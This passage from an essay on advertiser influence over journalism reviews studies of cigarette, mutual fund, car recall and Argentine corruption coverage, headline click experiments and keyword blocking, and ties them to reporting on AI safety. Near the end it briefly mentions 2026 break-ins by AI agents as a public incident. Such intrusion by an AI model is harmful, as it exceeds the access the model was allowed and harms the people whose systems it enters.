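The main objection to the cigarette study is that both the advertising and the coverage could depend on who reads the magazine. Cigarette companies bought space where they expected to reach smokers, and smokers may not enjoy articles about lung cancer. An editor who left out such articles might have been trying to please readers rather than advertisers. Reuter and Zitzewitz give the example of an imaginary magazine called *Muscle Cars*. If General Motors advertised there more than Toyota did and also got better reviews, perhaps the reviewers liked muscle cars and General Motors wanted to reach readers who liked them too.

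A publisher's convictions could also explain both a magazine's advertising and its coverage. *Tobacco's Deadly Secret* (Whelan 2002) describes a 1982 survey of 18 popular magazines by the American Council on Science and Health, the advocacy group that Whelan headed. The five magazines that refused cigarette advertising as a matter of policy had the best coverage of smoking. But a publisher who turns down the money because cigarettes kill people is also likely to print articles saying so.

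Warner and colleagues only partly answer the objection. They adjusted for other factors, but researchers can adjust only for what they can measure, and a reader's reluctance to hear about lung cancer is hard to measure. The finding that coverage fell as the share of revenue from cigarette advertising rose looks more convincing, but readers' tastes could produce the same pattern, since a magazine with more smokers among its readers would presumably attract more cigarette advertising.

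Writers' accounts give more direct evidence of pressure, though only about single articles. Whelan, who wrote for women's magazines in the 1970s, says that editors regularly removed her criticisms of smoking. One magazine commissioned a piece on protecting men from cancer, then returned it with full payment and a note saying there were too many ads that month to run it. Okie reports in *Tobacco Ads Snuff Out Anti-smoking Articles* that *Ladies' Home Journal* cut every reference to smoking from an article it had commissioned on women's health. *The New Republic* commissioned an article on how cigarette advertising affected the press but decided not to print it. The editors denied that advertising played any part in the decision. Such cases become public when a writer complains, so they don't show how common the practice was.

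Surveys in Europe found a similar pattern. The Surgeon General's *Women and Smoking* (2001) summarises a 1989 and 1990 survey of 71 women's magazines in 13 countries. It found that 69% accepted cigarette advertisements. Of the 63 magazines that answered a question about coverage, 22% had published an article of at least a page on smoking and health, and 41% had published nothing on the subject. Magazines that accepted cigarette advertisements were less likely to have covered it. A survey of 111 magazines in 1996 and 1997 had similar results.

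In the later survey, 55% of the magazines that replied accepted cigarette advertisements, but only four had chosen to refuse them as a policy, so publishers' convictions probably don't explain why most of the others had none. National laws may explain many of these cases, but readers in countries that restrict tobacco advertising may also worry more about smoking. One German magazine told tobacco companies when it was about to publish something on not smoking, so that they could withdraw their advertisements from that issue.

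A better test would be a case where advertising disappeared for reasons unrelated to what readers wanted to read. In June 2000, Philip Morris announced that it would withdraw cigarette advertisements from 42 magazines with many teenage readers, after critics accused it of marketing to children in breach of a legal settlement. Whelan expected coverage to improve, and she points to *Self*, which had carried 12 tobacco advertisements in the previous survey period. Its March 2002 issue had no tobacco advertisements and included two pages on quitting smoking. But this is only one issue, and magazines had also started to carry paid anti-smoking advertisements in 2000. Coverage of smoking had already improved between the mid-1980s and 1996 while the cigarette advertisements continued, so advertising money was not the only influence on it.

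Magazines that relied on cigarette advertising still wrote about cancer. *Covering Cancer?*, an exhibition by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society at the University of Alabama, displays American newsweeklies with cancer on the front cover and a cigarette advertisement on the back. If advertisers influenced these magazines, they did so by keeping smoking out of the coverage as a cause of the disease, which a count of cancer stories would not show.

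### Recommending the advertisers' funds

A mutual fund pools many people's savings and invests them in shares or bonds. Most fund companies, known as fund families, run several funds, and by the late 1990s Americans had thousands to choose from. Personal finance magazines recommended funds in articles such as "Best Funds to Buy Now". In 1996, after *Fortune* accused *Forbes* of making negative stories more positive to please advertisers, the editors of *Money*, *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* and *SmartMoney* all publicly denied that advertisers influenced their content. Advertisers did sometimes leave, as when the fund company Janus pulled its advertisements from *SmartMoney* after a critical article, although Janus said it was objecting to factual errors.

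Reuter and Zitzewitz studied fund recommendations published from 1997 to 2002 in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and those three magazines. They compared the recommendations with estimates of how much each fund family had spent on advertising in each publication. Their simplest comparison uses the "Money 100", *Money*'s annual list of recommended funds. The figures below, from their conference slides, are averages for 1998 to 2002.

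| Family's advertising in *Money*, previous 12 months | Families with a fund on the list | Individual funds on the list |
|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Under $100,000 | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| $100,000 to $500,000 | 37.5% | 1.3% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | 57.9% | 1.9% |
| Over $1 million | 83.8% | 3.0% |

The figures for fund families overstate the advantage of advertising, because big advertisers ran more funds and had more chances to appear. For individual funds, spending less than $500,000 brought no visible advantage, but funds from the heaviest advertisers appeared more than twice as often as those from non-advertisers. That gap could arise without bias if good funds both advertise more and deserve more recommendations. *Consumer Reports*, which takes no advertising, also tended to recommend funds from families that advertised heavily elsewhere.

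Reuter and Zitzewitz therefore compared funds with the same investment objective in the same month. In simplified form, they estimated

chance of a mention = *γ* × advertising + *β* × other characteristics + baseline

where "advertising" is what the fund's family had spent in that publication over the previous 12 months. The other characteristics include the fund's fees, its return over the past year, its size, the amount of new money coming in, whether it charged a sales commission, and its star rating from Morningstar, a research firm. They also include how often other publications had mentioned the fund and how much its family spent on advertising everywhere. The baseline is the usual rate of mentions for that kind of fund in that month. If a family's money bought no special treatment in the magazine where it advertised, *γ* should be close to zero.

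For favourable mentions in all three magazines, *γ* was well above zero. An average fund had about a 0.5% chance of making the Money 100, and another $1 million of advertising by its family was associated with an increase of 0.2 percentage points. At *SmartMoney*, the same amount roughly doubled a fund's monthly chance of about 0.2%. At *Kiplinger's*, it more than doubled a chance of about 0.08%. These chances are small because there were so many funds, but the effect on each magazine's choices was substantial. When Reuter and Zitzewitz used their equation to predict those choices with and without the effect of advertising, the lists differed by eight or nine funds out of 100 for *Money*, and by 22% to 23% of favourable mentions for the other two.

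### How well the fund study answers the objection

Readers' preferences could still explain these results. If *Money*'s subscribers liked a certain fund family, the family would have reason to advertise there and the magazine would have reason to write about its funds, even if neither influenced the other.

In one of several checks, Reuter and Zitzewitz tested whether readers' interest in certain fund families could explain the praise. If it did, editors should have printed more criticism of those families as well. More advertising went with more praise, but there was no sign of more criticism, and the difference was statistically significant. General curiosity is therefore an unlikely explanation, although people who already own a fund may prefer good news about it.

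Reuter and Zitzewitz also predicted each fund family's advertising spending in one magazine from its spending in the other two, and used the predicted spending in place of the actual spending. A taste peculiar to *Money*'s readers should not affect how much a family spends in *Kiplinger's*, so this method removes the effect of that taste. The results were similar. However, Reuter and Zitzewitz acknowledge that readers of all three magazines might share tastes, whose effect this method would not remove.

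The most persuasive check follows fund families as they started or stopped advertising, because a magazine's readers change slowly. Families that began advertising in *Money* in the six months before the Money 100 came out were more likely to appear on it, and *SmartMoney* showed a similar pattern. The evidence that families lost favourable mentions when they stopped advertising in *Kiplinger's* was weak. The check can't rule out that a family began advertising just when one of its funds became worth writing about.

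Reuter and Zitzewitz conclude that advertising probably did influence the recommendations, but concede that they cannot prove it without changes in advertising that had an outside cause. Their answer to the readership objection is much stronger than the cigarette study's, because fees and returns are recorded for every fund, while nobody has a comparable measure of how much readers wanted an article about lung cancer.

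The influence may have been unintentional. A former reporter at one of the magazines said it was common to search a database for funds that met certain criteria, then choose among them partly by which had senior people available to quote. Large advertisers visiting the magazine on business often arranged to meet reporters, so a reporter could favour advertisers just by calling people she knew.

The study offers less support for the idea that advertisers can prevent criticism. Advertisers' funds received slightly fewer negative mentions, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Negative mentions were also rare, with only 106 in the *Kiplinger's* analysis, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. This gap in the evidence matters for AI safety, where the worry is mostly about critical stories that outlets don't publish.

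### What happened to readers' money

Investors acted on the recommendations. A favourable mention in one of the magazines was associated with an extra 7% to 8% of money flowing into the fund over the next year, and a profile in the *New York Times* with about 15%. But the funds the magazines recommended did no better than the average fund of the same type. Funds profiled in the *Times* did somewhat better and the American share funds in *Consumer Reports* somewhat worse, though neither difference was statistically significant after Reuter and Zitzewitz adjusted for risk.

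Advertising does not appear to have made the advice worse. The funds that the equation predicted *SmartMoney* would pick earned 0.19 percentage points a month less than average when the equation included the effect of advertising, and 0.23 points less when it did not. The magazines were poor at picking funds that would do well, so they could replace one of their choices with an advertiser's fund without lowering readers' returns much.

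The magazines' preference for past returns over low fees may have been a more harmful bias, because low fees are a better guide to future returns. In the same test, choosing the cheapest funds would have beaten the average by about 0.15 points a month for *Kiplinger's* and 0.13 for *SmartMoney*. But the cheapest funds hardly change from month to month, which makes for dull articles, and readers who cared about fees would take less notice of advertisements for expensive funds. Reuter and Zitzewitz treated the preference as a legitimate editorial choice. They accept that if it was a form of advertiser influence, their finding that readers were not harmed would no longer hold.

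This kind of bias would help the whole industry, including companies that never bought an advertisement, so comparing advertisers with non-advertisers in the same magazine can't detect it. Similarly, a newspaper might give too little coverage to safety at all AI companies, whether or not they advertise with it, and a company-by-company comparison would then find no advertiser influence.

### Why the newspapers were different

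Reuter and Zitzewitz found no link between advertising and mentions at either national newspaper. Both newspapers depended far less on mutual fund advertising than the magazines did, as the table shows. The last column, calculated from the study's estimates, gives the change in the odds of a mention for each extra $1 million of advertising. For the magazines, it covers only favourable mentions.

| Publication | Advertising revenue from mutual funds | $1 million as a share of advertising revenue | Change in odds per $1 million |
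|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1.1% | 0.08% | −30% (not significant) |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 3.8% | 0.08% | +0.4% (not significant) |
| *Money* | 15.1% | 0.7% | +34% |
| *SmartMoney* | 15.9% | 1.8% | +108% |
| *Kiplinger's* | 28.2% | 2.3% | +127% |

Newspaper editors may have had higher standards. Reuter and Zitzewitz suggest that newspapers had more reputation to lose and attracted journalists who were less willing to slant their work. A million dollars also matters much less to a newspaper with more than $1.2 billion in advertising revenue than to a magazine with $44 million.

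By a rough calculation, advertising worth 1% of a magazine's advertising revenue went with similar increases in the odds of a mention at all three magazines (54% at *Money*, 49% at *SmartMoney* and 43% at *Kiplinger's*). If newspaper editors had been just as responsive, an extra $1 million would have raised the odds by only about 3%. The study could not have detected an effect that small, because its estimate for the *Wall Street Journal* has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and its estimate for the *Times* is far less precise. To supply 1% of the *Journal*'s advertising revenue, a fund family would have had to spend over $12 million a year, about a quarter of all the fund advertising the paper carried.

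The kinds of article also differed. The *Journal* mentions came from a daily news column that quoted fund managers, reported events such as a manager's departure, and rarely told readers what to buy. The *Times* mentions came from a weekly profile of one fund, about 200 in all. The *Journal*'s column gave less room to do an advertiser a favour than a list of 100 recommended funds did. So the newspaper results fit the idea that dependence on one industry is what matters, but they don't test it separately.

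Newspapers can also become dependent on a single company. *A Friendly Turn*, a set of slides on advertising and news coverage, contrasts a newspaper that got 18.65% of its revenue from General Motors with another that got 2.50%. A specialist technology site could depend on AI companies much as *Kiplinger's* did on mutual funds. A central question is therefore how much of publishers' revenue comes from technology companies.

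Competition between outlets may not correct bias in favor of advertisers. Reuter and Zitzewitz point out that newspapers with opposite politics can partly offset each other's political bias, but few outlets have a reason to be biased against advertisers.

### Reviews of other products, and a result for news

Researchers have found similar effects in other product reviews. In an earlier study, Reuter compared ratings in *Wine Spectator*, which takes advertising, with those in *Wine Advocate*, which does not. Wines from *Wine Spectator*'s advertisers scored slightly higher there than their *Wine Advocate* ratings would predict. About half of the difference came from the magazine tasting advertisers' wines a second time. The rest might reflect an honest difference in taste. A study quoted on the blog IPdigIT (2014) found that manufacturers' advertising influenced the scores in car reviews. The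 researchers had tried to rule out the possibility that good scores were attracting the advertising.

These are all opinions about products, where an editor can help an advertiser by adjusting a score or adding a name to a list. Suppressing a news story may not help the advertiser, since a competitor may publish it anyway. Gregory Miller's study, the only one on wrongdoing that Reuter and Zitzewitz cite, examined companies that American regulators had found guilty of accounting fraud. It found that the press was just as likely to break the story when the company belonged to one of the 15 industries that advertise most. But Miller used figures for whole industries, so he could easily have missed a newspaper that protected its own biggest advertiser. Car safety recalls allow a closer comparison, because researchers can match each newspaper's coverage of a manufacturer's recalls with that manufacturer's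 advertising spending in the same paper.

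## Car safety recalls in American newspapers

A car manufacturer that finds a dangerous defect has to recall the cars, which means notifying the owners and repairing the fault for free. In the United States, recalls go through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, and become public, so any newspaper can report one without an investigation or an inside source. If one paper prints three articles about a recall and another prints none, both had the same facts available, so the difference must come from the newspapers, their readers or their advertisers.

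Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, used recalls to separate the influence of advertisers from that of readers. They collected the recalls of the nine largest manufacturers in the American market from 2000 to 2014 and searched 115 national and local daily newspapers for articles about recalls. They found more than 13,600, according to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study, *Newspapers report on car safety recalls less when manufacturers advertise more* (2020). They also gathered monthly data on what manufacturers and local dealers spent on advertising in each newspaper, and survey data on which makes of car people owned in each area.

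The 13,600 articles were spread over 115 newspapers and 15 years, which comes to about eight per newspaper per year, or fewer than one per manufacturer. In the great majority of months, a given newspaper printed nothing about a given manufacturer's recalls. Beattie and colleagues therefore examined both whether a paper published anything about a recall and how many articles it ran if it did.

### Comparing newspapers and manufacturers at once

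Simply comparing two newspapers or two manufacturers would be misleading. Suppose manufacturers X and Y both recall cars in the same month. X advertises heavily in the *Herald*, Y does not, and neither advertises in the *Post*.

| Newspaper | Articles on X's recall | Articles on Y's recall | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Herald* | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| *Post* | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The *Herald* ran as many articles about X, its advertiser, as about Y. The *Post* ran three more about X than about Y, presumably because X's recall was more serious. The *Herald* ran five fewer articles than the *Post* about X, but also two fewer about Y, so it may print less about recalls in general. After allowing for that and for the seriousness of X's recall, the *Herald* ran three fewer articles about X than one would expect.

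A regression makes the same comparison across many newspapers, manufacturers and months. Its general form is

*Y*ₙₘₜ = *β* × *Ad*ₙₘₜ + *γ* × *Own*ₙₘₜ + *a*ₙₜ + *b*ₘₜ + *c*ₙₘ + error

where *Y* is the number of articles that newspaper *n* prints about manufacturer *m*'s recalls in month *t*. *Ad* is what the manufacturer spent on advertising in that newspaper over the previous two years, and *Own* is the share of local drivers who own that make of car. If advertising reduces coverage, *β* is negative. The terms *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed effects, which are separate baselines for each newspaper in each month, each manufacturer in each month, and each pairing of a newspaper with a manufacturer. Researchers often estimate several versions of such an equation, with more or fewer of these baselines, because each one removes a different rival explanation.

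- The newspaper-month baseline, *a*, captures how much a newspaper prints about recalls in general that month. It removes the possibility that papers with a lot of car advertising are small, short of staff or busy with a local election.
- The manufacturer-month baseline, *b*, captures everything about a company's recalls that is the same for all newspapers, such as the number of cars and the danger of the defect. It removes the possibility that big advertisers happen to have dull recalls.
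- The newspaper-manufacturer baseline, *c*, captures any lasting tie between a paper and a company. A Detroit newspaper might go easy on a local carmaker that employs half its readers, whatever the carmaker spends on advertising. With this baseline included, *β* depends only on how coverage changes when a manufacturer's advertising in that newspaper changes.

Even with all three, the equation can't remove an influence that is specific to one newspaper and one manufacturer and changes over time. For example, a manufacturer that opened a factory in a town might start advertising in the local paper just as the town began to feel friendlier towards it. Causation could also run backwards, if a manufacturer moves its advertising away from a newspaper that has begun to cover its recalls heavily. Measuring advertising over the two years before the coverage helps with this, though a long-running quarrel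 could still affect both the advertising and the coverage.

### Why readers' tastes are a weaker objection here

In the magazine studies, readers' preferences could produce the same pattern as advertisers' influence. With recalls, readers and advertisers want opposite things, since a car's owner has good reason to learn that its brakes may fail, while the company would prefer less publicity. According to the Carnegie Mellon announcement, the study found that owners of a recalled make wanted more information.

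Manufacturers probably advertise most where many people already drive their cars, so if newspapers merely followed their readers' interests, a manufacturer's recalls should get more coverage in the papers where it advertises most. An imperfect measure of car ownership would then hide some of the advertisers' influence, whereas in the cigarette study an imperfect measure of readers' tastes could have made advertisers appear to have influence when they had none. A few loyal owners may prefer not to hear bad news about their car, but it is hard to believe they outnumber those who want the free repair.

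### Less coverage for regular advertisers

Newspapers were less likely to publish any article about a manufacturer's recalls if it had spent more on advertising with them over the previous two years. When they did cover the recalls, they published fewer articles about those manufacturers. The announcement gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

In their abstract, Beattie and colleagues describe the favoured companies as those that advertised "more regularly", which fits the idea that publishers fear losing future income. A company that buys a page every week has more future spending to withdraw than one that bought a single large campaign.

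The reduction in coverage was larger for recalls that involved many vehicles or severe defects. Readers most need to know about these recalls, and newspapers are normally more likely to print a story when it is bad news on a large scale. These recalls are also the most likely to damage a manufacturer's reputation, so the company has more reason to care about them, which is how Beattie and colleagues explain the larger reduction. But part of the pattern could arise because minor recalls get so little coverage anyway. If hardly any newspaper covers a recall of 900 cars with a faulty warning label, newspapers that carry the manufacturer's ads can't cover it much less than others do.

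The bias was strongest when small newspapers carried advertisements from local car dealers. A dealer who spends a few thousand dollars a month is unimportant to a national newspaper but may be one of a small-town newspaper's largest customers. The mutual fund study provided weaker evidence that bias depends on how much a publication relies on an advertiser. The recall evidence is more convincing because the newspapers were all covering the same kind of event.

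Beattie and colleagues also report that less news coverage of recalls was associated with more fatal accidents, and call this evidence suggestive. A causal link is plausible because an owner who never hears of a recall may keep driving a dangerous car. But manufacturers also write to registered owners, so coverage can only help those whom the letter did not reach or persuade, such as people who bought the car second-hand. The researchers used data on deaths nationwide, which makes it harder to link a death to what any one newspaper left out.

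### Silence without a request

A newspaper may publish fewer articles because a dealer complained to the publisher, because an editor expected a complaint, or because a reporter who covers new models has grown fond of the company. Any of these would make *β* negative, so a negative *β* isn't enough to identify the cause.

Chrysler wrote to about a hundred newspapers and magazines where it advertised, requiring them to warn it in advance of any articles on sexual, political or social issues, or anything else that readers might find provocative or offensive. *What do the Papers Sell?* (Ellman and Germano, 2009) develops an economic theory of such demands, and an earlier version of the paper quotes the letter from a 1997 *Wall Street Journal* report. Ellman and Germano also cite NBC, which lost Coca-Cola's advertising in 1970 after it broadcast a documentary criticizing the company's working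 conditions in Florida. NBC then stopped making documentaries about controversial domestic issues that involved an important advertiser.

The NBC case shows why open pressure may be rare even where advertisers have a lot of influence. Once a broadcaster avoids the subject, the advertiser has nothing to complain about. In a survey that Ellman and Germano cite, 33% of journalists said that media organisations avoid, to a great or moderate extent, stories unfavourable to major advertisers, whether intentionally or not. The survey measured journalists' opinions about their industry, and many may have been repeating what they had heard about others.

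Like the fund study, the recall comparison can't detect underreporting that benefits a whole industry. If the *Herald* printed half as many recall stories about every manufacturer to keep its weekly motoring supplement full, the newspaper-month baseline would absorb the entire reduction. Ellman and Germano argue that advertisers often want newspapers to leave out the same stories. A report on the dangers of smoking hurts every tobacco company, and news about global warming can hurt both oil companies and carmakers. A recall is less likely to hurt the whole industry, since a driver who loses faith in one make can buy another.

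### What competition should do in theory

Whether an editor can safely leave out a story depends partly on what rival newspapers print. Ellman and Germano assume that readers value accurate news and that advertisers value readers who are receptive to advertisements. Reporting on some subjects makes readers less receptive. An article about faulty brakes, for example, might make them less receptive to the car advertisement next to it.

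In the simplest case of a monopoly newspaper, the owner reports fully on a subject only if

*s* > *α* × *ρ* × *t*

The left side, *s*, is how much more a reader will pay for a newspaper that covers the subject. On the right, *α* is the number of advertisers, *ρ* is the newspaper's share of what each advertiser gains from reaching a reader, and *t* is the fraction of that gain that the coverage destroys. Suppose there are ten advertisers, each gains $1 per reader, the newspaper keeps half, and full coverage destroys a tenth of the gain. Advertising then brings in $5.00 per reader without the coverage and $4.50 with it. If readers would pay only 30 cents more for the coverage, the monopolist loses 20 cents per reader by reporting, so it does not cover the subject.

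Now suppose that two newspapers share 1,000 readers, and that advertising is valuable enough for both papers to be free. If both stay silent, each has 500 readers and earns $2,500. If one starts to report fully, readers prefer it, and in this simplified model they all switch to it. That paper then earns 1,000 × $4.50 = $4,500. The other paper has to report fully too or lose its readers. Once both do, each earns $2,250, which is $250 less than when both were silent, but readers get the news.

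More advertising strengthens this effect. With 20 advertisers instead of 10, a newspaper that starts reporting what its competitors leave out raises its earnings from $5,000 to $9,000, a gain of $4,000 instead of $2,000. Ellman and Germano call it a paradox that more advertising can eventually reduce the bias towards advertisers, though only where newspapers compete.

Advertisers can undo this by threatening to withdraw. If all ten refuse to advertise in any newspaper that covers the subject, a paper that covers it alone still wins 1,000 readers, but it can earn at most 30 cents from each, or $300. That is less than the $2,500 it would earn by staying silent, so neither newspaper covers the subject. The advertisers don't have to coordinate, because companies that dislike the same news will each make the same demand. They also don't have to carry out the threat, as long as publishers believe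 it.

Germano and Meier (2013), in *Concentration and self-censorship in commercial media*, describe a way for competition to matter without any threat. They assume that companies spend a fixed fraction of their sales on advertising and divide it among outlets according to audience. Bad news about a product reduces sales and therefore the advertising budget that all the outlets share. An outlet's advertising revenue is

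*sᵢ* × *η* × *C*(*x*)

where *sᵢ* is its share of the audience, *η* is the fraction of sales that companies spend on advertising, and *C*(*x*) is total sales, which fall as the amount of sensitive news, *x*, rises.

The number of owners matters because each bears only part of the lost advertising. Suppose a series of articles on unsafe cars would reduce advertising in a city by $1 million and attract readers worth $200,000 to the outlet that ran it. With ten owners of equal size, the one that ran the series would lose $100,000 in advertising and still come out ahead. With only two, it would lose $500,000, more than the new readers are worth, so it would not run the series. Adding outlets under the same owners may reduce coverage further, because a reader who leaves one newspaper for better coverage may move to another owned by the same company.

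In an earlier version of their paper, Germano and Meier illustrate this with studies of climate change coverage. In a sample of articles from leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002, 53% gave equal attention to the scientific consensus and to the view that natural fluctuations explained the warming. The figure for American television news, which depends more on advertising and has fewer owners, was 70%. In English-language Indian newspapers, which face more competition, 98% of articles endorsed the consensus. The ordering fits the theory, but American politicians were also fighting over climate policy, and American reporters tend to quote both sides of a political dispute. The three groups of outlets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show much about competition.

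### What competition and Craigslist did in practice

The recall data provide a better test, because Beattie and colleagues could compare newspapers in many local markets within one country. They found that competition for readers from other newspapers reduced the bias in favour of advertisers. This supports both theories' prediction that a newspaper with rivals has more to lose by withholding news. It is also some evidence against the idea that manufacturers had silenced newspapers everywhere with credible threats, since such threats cancel the benefit of competition in Ellman and Germano's model. The result doesn't rule out threats against a few small newspapers.

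Germano and Meier's theory needs an adjustment to explain the recall findings. If every outlet received advertising in proportion to its audience, manufacturers would not favour particular newspapers, and the recall study would have nothing to compare. In the earlier version of their paper, Germano and Meier note that self-censorship becomes more likely at outlets where advertisers concentrate their spending. Beattie and colleagues found this pattern, which could arise without any dealer telephoning a newspaper.

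Cities with several newspapers tend to be larger than cities with one, and their newspapers have a wider range of advertisers and depend less on any one car dealer. Since the bias was strongest at small newspapers with dealer advertising, some of the apparent benefit of competition could be due to size.

Competition for advertising had the opposite effect from competition for readers. Beattie and colleagues measured online competition using the arrival of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that entered different American cities at different times. Craigslist took away advertisements for flats, jobs and used furniture, which were placed by people who rarely care what a newspaper prints about recalls. Newspapers then depended more on large companies, and the bias grew. For example, a hypothetical newspaper with revenue of $10 million, including $1 million from a carmaker, depends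 on that company for 10% of its income. If the newspaper loses $3 million of classified advertising, the carmaker's share rises to about 14%, even though its spending hasn't changed.

The Craigslist result is evidence that financial weakness can increase advertisers' influence as well as reduce the amount of news, because a shortage of reporters would not by itself widen the gap in coverage between advertisers and other companies. But Craigslist did not choose its cities at random, and newspapers in the cities it entered early may already have been changing for other reasons.

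Graham Beattie, one of the researchers, concludes that regulators should limit the concentration of media ownership and encourage competition between outlets. The Craigslist finding complicates this advice, because splitting one prosperous newspaper into two poor ones would give readers a choice but also make each paper more dependent on its largest advertisers.

### Government advertising and corruption in Argentina

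A study of a different kind of advertiser helps show whether the recall result is specific to cars. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) compares how much front-page space the four main Argentine newspapers gave to government corruption from 1998 to 2007 with how much government advertising each newspaper received. As with car recalls, the advertiser wanted less coverage of a plainly newsworthy subject.

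When a newspaper's monthly government advertising was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount by which it varied), its coverage of corruption was lower by 0.23 of a front page per month. This difference, about one front page every four months or 18% of a standard deviation in coverage, is noticeable but far from a blackout.

An earlier draft reported a much bigger effect. The draft, as quoted in *Markets in Everything* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, put the reduction at almost half a front page per month, or 37% of a standard deviation, for an extra 0.26 million pesos at 2000 prices. The revised effect was in the same direction but about half the size, which is a reason to be careful with any single figure for advertiser influence.

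The draft's comparison used fixed effects for newspapers, months and individual scandals, to account for some newspapers being generally more hostile to the government, corruption dominating the news in some months, and some scandals being more serious. These controls don't show whether the advertising or the friendlier coverage came first, since a government can reward a newspaper that has already become friendlier. Over ten years the government could also raise or cut its advertising for political reasons unrelated to reaching readers, which a car dealer could hardly afford to do for long. Ellman and Germano extend their theory of advertisers' threats to include governments, because anyone who can withdraw a large part of a newspaper's income has the same power.

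According to Nieman Lab, a journalism site at Harvard, the two largest newspapers, *Clarín* and *La Nación*, were less sensitive to government advertising than the smaller two. Small newspapers were also the vulnerable ones in the American recall study. Nieman Lab suggests this may be an advantage of having a few large newspapers instead of many small ones, which is almost the reverse of Beattie's advice. Both views could be right if a newspaper needs rivals as well as enough other income to protect it, but four newspapers are too few to test that.

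Di Tella and Franceschelli also looked at scoops, which the recall study cannot measure. When a newspaper received more government money, it covered fewer of the scandals that other papers had uncovered, at least on its front page, and produced fewer scoops of its own. Ignoring a scandal that another paper uncovered resembles ignoring a recall, because the facts are already public, whereas a scoop that was never produced leaves no public record to compare the paper's coverage with. The recall design could be applied to AI incidents that are already public, such as the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, but it would miss an investigation into skipped safety tests that a newspaper never began.

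## Advertising sold by the click, blocked keywords and smaller newsrooms

Most advertisers, such as shoe companies, have no stake in what newspapers report about AI. Their money can still affect that reporting through payment by the click, keyword blocking and the size of the newsroom.

### What people click on

The best evidence on what makes readers click comes from Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a single story. Upworthy showed the most promising ones to different visitors at random and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) began with 22,743 of these experiments, in which about 105,000 headlines were shown more than 370 million times. After they excluded experiments that varied only the picture beside the headline, 12,448 experiments and 53,699 headlines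 remained.

Robertson and colleagues counted positive and negative words using a standard dictionary. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to the click rate, which averaged only 1.39% of impressions. If Upworthy showed a headline 100,000 times, it would get about 1,390 clicks on average, and one more negative word would add about 32.

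Readers were shown headlines at random, so their tastes can't explain the difference, whereas they could in the magazine studies. However, Matias (2024), who helped to publish the archive of experiments, reported that a caching fault had probably spoiled the randomization in 22% of the tests, between June 2013 and January 2014. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests, and the results hardly changed.

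A gain of 2.3% is small compared with the effect of other differences between headlines. In one experiment, Upworthy tried four headlines on a story about a little girl and some cartoons. Each contained exactly one word listed as negative in the dictionary, such as "crushed" or "troubling", but their click rates ranged from 0.66% to 1.10%. An editor who wants traffic can evidently gain more by changing other things about a headline than by making it more negative.

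Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words linked to fear and anger would attract clicks, but a one-standard-deviation increase in fear words lowered the odds of a click by 0.7%, and anger words had no clear effect. Words linked to sadness raised the odds by 0.7%. The fear result gives some reason to doubt that stories of AI doom attract clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click in private but share in public, and much of the earlier research on fear and anger had measured sharing. Another study, *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024), found what its title states. A frightening AI story might therefore spread because people share it, even if its headline puts some readers off.

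### Alarming AI stories and slow ones

Upworthy's experiments compared headlines for the same story, so they don't measure whether readers prefer an article about extinction to one about testing standards. The evidence on that is anecdotal. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, written by a critic of the people who warn about extinction, collects some of it. A *Guardian* journalist wrote that the paper's article on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios. A *Financial Times* essay calling for slowing the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the paper's website the day it came out, according to its author.

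Writers tend to mention their most popular stories, and nobody keeps a list of alarming AI stories that drew few readers. Still, a fivefold difference is far larger than the effect of any one word in Upworthy's headlines, so a story's subject probably affects revenue more than the wording of its headline does.

In the Upworthy data, headlines about government and the economy drew fewer clicks than those on other topics but gained the most from negative words. This suggests that an outlet that depends on clicks would tend to skip a draft law on AI testing or cover it as a fiasco. That is a guess by analogy, because the study had no topic group for technology.

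Cost pushes in the same direction. Suppose advertisers pay an invented rate of $15 for every 1,000 views. Rewriting a company's launch announcement for $300 pays for itself after 20,000 views. The month-long investigation into skipped safety tests from the earlier example cost $11,000, so it would need about 733,000 views. A more alarming headline costs nothing extra, but it is very unlikely to attract enough views to close that gap.

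Timothy B. Lee, who has covered technology for Vox and Ars Technica, wrote in a 2024 essay republished by Nieman Lab that shallow or sensational technology stories take fewer resources to produce and often attract more readers. In December 2023, the self-driving car company Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 7 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had been in 75% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Another reporter told Lee that he would write something short about it that no one would want to read. Any serious crash involving a self-driving car gets wide coverage, even if the car wasn't at fault.

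Lee also criticizes a *Washington Post* story about a surge in fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. The story left out how many miles drivers had covered with Autopilot switched on, and without that figure nobody can tell whether Autopilot made driving more or less dangerous. In both cases the missing information might have reassured readers. Newsrooms seeking clicks can leave out good news about safety as easily as careful warnings.

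Publications also have little financial reason to hire reporters with technical expertise. Someone with a computer science degree can earn more as an engineer than as a reporter, and most readers won't notice whether a technology story gets the details right. Lee points out that a rigorous reporter may cost a publication money by killing sensational stories that would have drawn traffic. He makes an exception for Ars Technica, which is free and carries advertising, because its readers include many engineers who would point out a slight error within minutes. So advertising doesn't have to produce shallow reporting if the audience can tell the difference. Lee argues mostly from his own career, and he sells a newsletter that offers the kind of coverage he finds lacking, but his account of the costs seems right.

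### How a word list takes money from a page

Publishers sell much of their online advertising space in automated auctions. Before the auction, companies such as Integral Ad Science (IAS) and DoubleVerify scan the page and label it with risks such as violence or drugs. If the page fails an advertiser's requirements, the advertiser's bidding software does not bid. The crudest form of this screening is keyword blocking, which excludes a page if a single listed word appears in the article or its web address. The industry calls all such screening "brand safety".

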